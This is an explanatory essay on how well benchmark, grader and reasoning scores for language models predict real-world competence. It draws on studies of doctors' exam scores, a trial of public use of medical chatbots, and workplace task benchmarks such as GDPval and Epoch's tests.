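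Studies of graders mostly report agreement with experts, because experts can rate a few hundred responses in days, while measuring results in practice can take years. Some research on human exams also uses measures other than results in practice. Several studies in the systematic review *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (2016) relate medical students' exam results to their results on other exams.

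Agreement with experts is also the weakest evidence. The grader and the expert read the same text, so both can miss an invented citation, and both may favour a response that is well laid out. High agreement also guarantees little about results. On MedThink-Bench, the set of 500 hard medical questions, the highest correlation between the model judge's scores and the experts' was 0.87. Suppose the experts' scores in turn had a correlation of 0.5 with results for patients. The judge's correlation with those results would then have to lie within

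0.87 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.5²)),

which runs from about 0.01 to 0.86. The judge could be an excellent predictor or a useless one.

### Why answers and reasoning agree in one field and not another

Scores for answers and for reasoning agree very closely in FinChain, the finance benchmark, but only moderately in MedThink-Bench, so it can matter which one an evaluator uses.

| | FinChain | MedThink-Bench |
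|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers and reasoning | above 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Task | textbook calculation with a few steps | hard medical question with answer options |
| Responses | 100, from five models together | 500 from each of twelve models |
| Score for the answer | experts' rating from 1 to 5 | right or wrong according to the key |
| Score for the reasoning | the same experts' rating from 1 to 5 | share of the necessary steps that experts found |

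Much of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the figures. Xie and colleagues pooled strong and weak models, which raises the correlation. The MedThink-Bench figure is an average, apparently of one correlation for each model, so differences between models don't raise it.

The answer format lowers the medical figure further. Suppose a model's reasoning scores follow a bell curve, and it answers correctly whenever its reasoning is better than average and otherwise guesses among four options. The correlation between its reasoning scores and its correct answers would be only about 0.62, even though its reasoning fully determines whether it is correct except when it guesses. The medical figure of 0.44 is much closer to that ceiling than to 1.

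Differences between the tasks probably also explain some of the gap. The answer to a calculation is the result of its last step, so an early error usually carries through to the answer. A missing step may or may not make a medical answer wrong, but the reasoning score gives all the expert's steps equal weight. Zhou and colleagues found about the same correlation, 0.46, when the model judge scored the reasoning instead of the experts doing so.

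The two correlations therefore show only how much the choice between judging models by their answers and judging them by their reasoning matters, and it matters more in medicine than in finance. They don't show which is the better guide to competence, or that models reason less soundly in medicine.

### What exam scores predict about doctors

Human exams are a useful comparison because researchers have followed thousands of doctors into practice. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) studied 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, medical regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them.

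The doctors had also taken a written exam, so the researchers could compare five kinds of score. The table shows how the rate of upheld complaints changed when a score was two standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average candidate and one in the bottom 2% or 3%. Reliability measures how consistent a score is, from 0 to 1.

| Score | How examiners obtained it | Reliability | Change in complaints |
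|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | written answers on the critical points of 36 to 40 cases | 0.64 | +51% |
| Communication | observation with three or four simulated patients | 0.41 | +38% |
| Multiple choice | about 450 questions | 0.91 | +25% |
| Problem solving | written answers after seeing simulated patients | 0.54 | +2% |
| History and examination | checklist completed by an observer | 0.66 | −2% |

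Chance could easily have produced the last two changes. This is a problem for process-based evaluation, because the checklist is the closest of the five to step-by-step scoring. An observer used it to record how a candidate questioned and examined the patient, and the result was unrelated even to complaints about the quality of care. Low reliability can't explain this, since the communication score was less reliable and still predicted complaints.

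Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the choice of material explains the difference. The clinical decision cases concentrate on points where doctors tend to make errors that affect patients. Their scoring also allowed for better and worse responses instead of a single correct answer. The researchers recommend choosing checklist items that target such errors too. A rubric for a model could follow that advice by giving the most weight to decisions that can do harm.

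The plausible ranges for clinical decisions (25% to 84%) and multiple choice (3% to 50%) overlap, so the study doesn't establish that clinical decisions are the better predictor. Complaints are also a limited measure because they reflect what patients notice. More than half of the upheld complaints were about attitude or communication, and a patient is unlikely to notice that a doctor failed to ask a relevant question.

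The scores are also weak predictors for any one doctor, because upheld complaints are rare even among low scorers. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, or about one every 23 years, compared with 2.51 per 100 years in the top quarter.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined patient deaths, an outcome that is harder to dispute. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients. It compared the doctors' certification exam scores with "milestone" ratings, which training programmes use to record a trainee's progress.

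Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those of doctors in the bottom quarter. The overall death rate was 3.5%, so this is a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of highly rated doctors did no better than those of low-rated doctors. They were an estimated 2.7% more likely to die, but anything from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely is plausible, so a small benefit remains possible.

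The ratings do predict how patients judge their doctors. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (2023) covers 9,340 doctors and links low ratings for professionalism and communication to more complaints in the first year of practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (2025) links the same two ratings to how patients later described their doctors' behaviour, but calls the link to clinical outcomes less clear. It cites a study of surgeons that found no association between overall ratings and complications.

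Together, the studies suggest that measures predict the outcomes that resemble them. Scores on knowledge exams predict whether patients survive, and ratings of communication predict whether patients complain. The studies don't show that process-based evaluation in general predicts competence better than final-answer accuracy, or the reverse.

The most relevant exam for language models is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), because the benchmark MedQA includes questions from American board exams. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital, or about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27. Differences between doctors accounted for only about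 5% of the variation in mortality, so even a perfect exam could predict little of it. The researchers did the study within the organisation that manages the exam's data, though an earlier analysis of the same records found almost the same effect.

Some published studies link test scores to earlier work rather than later work. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) reports that patients of hospital doctors in the top quarter on its continuing assessment had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The patients were treated in the two years before the test, so the result shows that good scores and good care go together, but not that the scores predict care.

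### Why the link may not carry over to models

An exam score works as a proxy for competence in people because of their other training and experience. All the doctors in these studies had finished medical school and worked under supervision for years, and had learned to examine a patient, notice when a story doesn't fit and ask a colleague for help. The exam then separated better from worse among doctors who could all do the basic job, but a model can get the same score without that training or experience.

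The Canadian data suggest that abilities are only loosely linked even in people, although the usual view is that human abilities go together and a model's may not. Multiple-choice scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with communication scores and 0.36 with problem-solving scores. People reliably share the minimum competence that their training guarantees, more than they share a close link between skills. This makes the problem worse for models, because nobody can assume they have that minimum.

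Slight evidence suggests that models, too, can be stronger in one area than in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gaps are only a few points, and a program can check much of the work in both subjects. The difference between a model's ability to answer exam questions and its ability to deal with a confused patient is likely to be larger.

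### Members of the public using a model

The best direct test of that difference is a randomised trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were worried about. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

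One group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The other groups each talked to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Stage | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| Model during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
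| Participant's final response | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a model as for those who used one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action. The models alone chose it 56.3% of the time on average, while participants using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time.

The table shows two separate drops in performance. Some participants left out important symptoms, so the model never suggested the right condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model suggested a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were relevant.

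The models also sometimes gave bad advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The lack of a relationship is less conclusive than those cases, because each of the ten scenarios had only about 24 questions, which makes the individual scores rough.

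Language models also acted as patients in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results for each scenario were unrelated to people's results for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully or take the advice more seriously. Still, the trial shows that a model's performance on a complete, well-written case can be a poor predictor of its usefulness to a person who doesn't know which facts matter.

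Grading the models' reasoning on the complete scenarios would not have revealed this either, because the main failures arose in the exchange of information with the participant. A test that gives the model credit for asking about missing facts, like the consultation questions in PLawBench, comes closer to measuring the skill that was lacking.

### Comparing finished work

For office work, the nearest equivalent is to have professionals judge the documents a model produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the product may be a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's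 and say which is better.

In the updated results, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in roughly 74% of comparisons. Newer models have since attempted the tasks, and in June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with a score of 1890. That score can't be compared with the 74% because it isn't a share of comparisons won against people.

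GDPval's tasks are much closer to a job than exam questions are, but its score records which document an expert prefers, not whether a client could rely on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that format influences reviewers. It reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, won only 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint slides. The plain-text tasks may instead have been harder or given the model less opportunity to stand out.

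In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background for themselves and use the right tools, and the researchers graded them as they would grade a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% of the rubric on average.

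A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that then led Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

This result is compatible with GDPval's 74%. In GDPval, a model succeeds by matching or beating one other document, which may have faults, whereas at Epoch it has to reach a fixed standard. A design that satisfies two thirds of the criteria may still be unusable. The tasks also differ, because those at Epoch include finding the relevant background.

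Hong's result also suggests that the index may rank models correctly without showing whether the best one is good enough. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but not for one deciding whether to replace a member of staff. The two rejected research papers that agents wrote from start to finish are consistent with this.

Both sets of results have limits. Epoch is a small organisation that wrote its own tasks and standards, and staff at another firm might accept work that Epoch would reject. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are: developers sometimes train models for a particular test, benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and their designers often aim to measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people.

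### Do process scores predict better than answer scores?

None of these studies settles whether a model's reasoning score predicts its later work better than its answer score does. GDPval and the Epoch tests score finished work, and Bean and colleagues compared real use only with answer scores and simulated conversations. FinChain, EngTrace and MedThink-Bench score both answers and steps, but they compare the step scores with experts' judgments, not with later performance. The PRIME experiments, in which rewarding sound derivations raised scores on other benchmarks, concern what to reward in training, not what to measure.

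Comparing models with each other would be a weak way to find out which measures predict competence in real work, because there are too few models. With twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.6 between a score and later performance is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. Such a study could show that one score predicts performance better than another only if the difference were very large.

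Comparing tasks within a model is more promising, and symbolic templates would make it cheap. EngTrace already gives every model 15 questions from each template. An evaluator could take the templates on which a model got the first question right, divide them by whether its reasoning on that question was sound, and compare its accuracy on the other 14 questions. If the model got 95% right where its reasoning had been sound and 70% where it had been flawed, the process score would contain information that the first answer did not. If both figures were 95%, grading the reasoning would add expense but no information about later accuracy.

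The test would need harder problems than EngTrace's, where nearly all the errors behind correct answers were arithmetic slips. The competition problems on which models guess formulas or search for numbers would be better. Even then, the test would only show how well reasoning scores predict success on similar questions. To learn how well they predict success in real work, a firm would have to score a model's reasoning on real assignments and then record which assignments caused problems.

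### When results are enough

The case for judging a model by its results is strongest where someone can check them reliably and often. Suppose a firm uses a model to match payments to invoices and finds out within days whether each match was right. After 10,000 matches with 100 errors, it knows the error rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Grading the model's explanations would do little to make that estimate more precise, though it could help show why the errors occur. The firm needs to keep checking, because the estimate applies only while the invoices and the model stay much the same.

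Measuring rare errors takes many cases. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases, a firm would have to check about 30,000 cases and find none. Small differences in a rare outcome can take even more cases to detect. If patients had a seven-day death rate of 3.5% under one model and 3.2% under another, a trial would need more than 50,000 patients per model to have a good chance of finding the difference. A hospital can't run such a trial every time a developer releases a new version.

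Waiting for results is even worse when an error can do serious harm or is slow to appear. A wrong assumption in the design of a bridge or a pension fund may do no visible harm for decades. Checking the steps gives an engineer or actuary a chance to find it before anyone is hurt. One piece of work can also contain dozens of steps to check.

That argument holds only if the steps being checked are the ones that matter, and the Canadian checklist shows that experts can get this wrong. Evaluators can guard against this by first testing the criteria on common cases where results arrive quickly. For example, a hospital could grade a model's reasoning about pneumonia and see whether low grades go with more readmissions. If they don't, the hospital has little reason to trust the same criteria for a disease it sees once a year.
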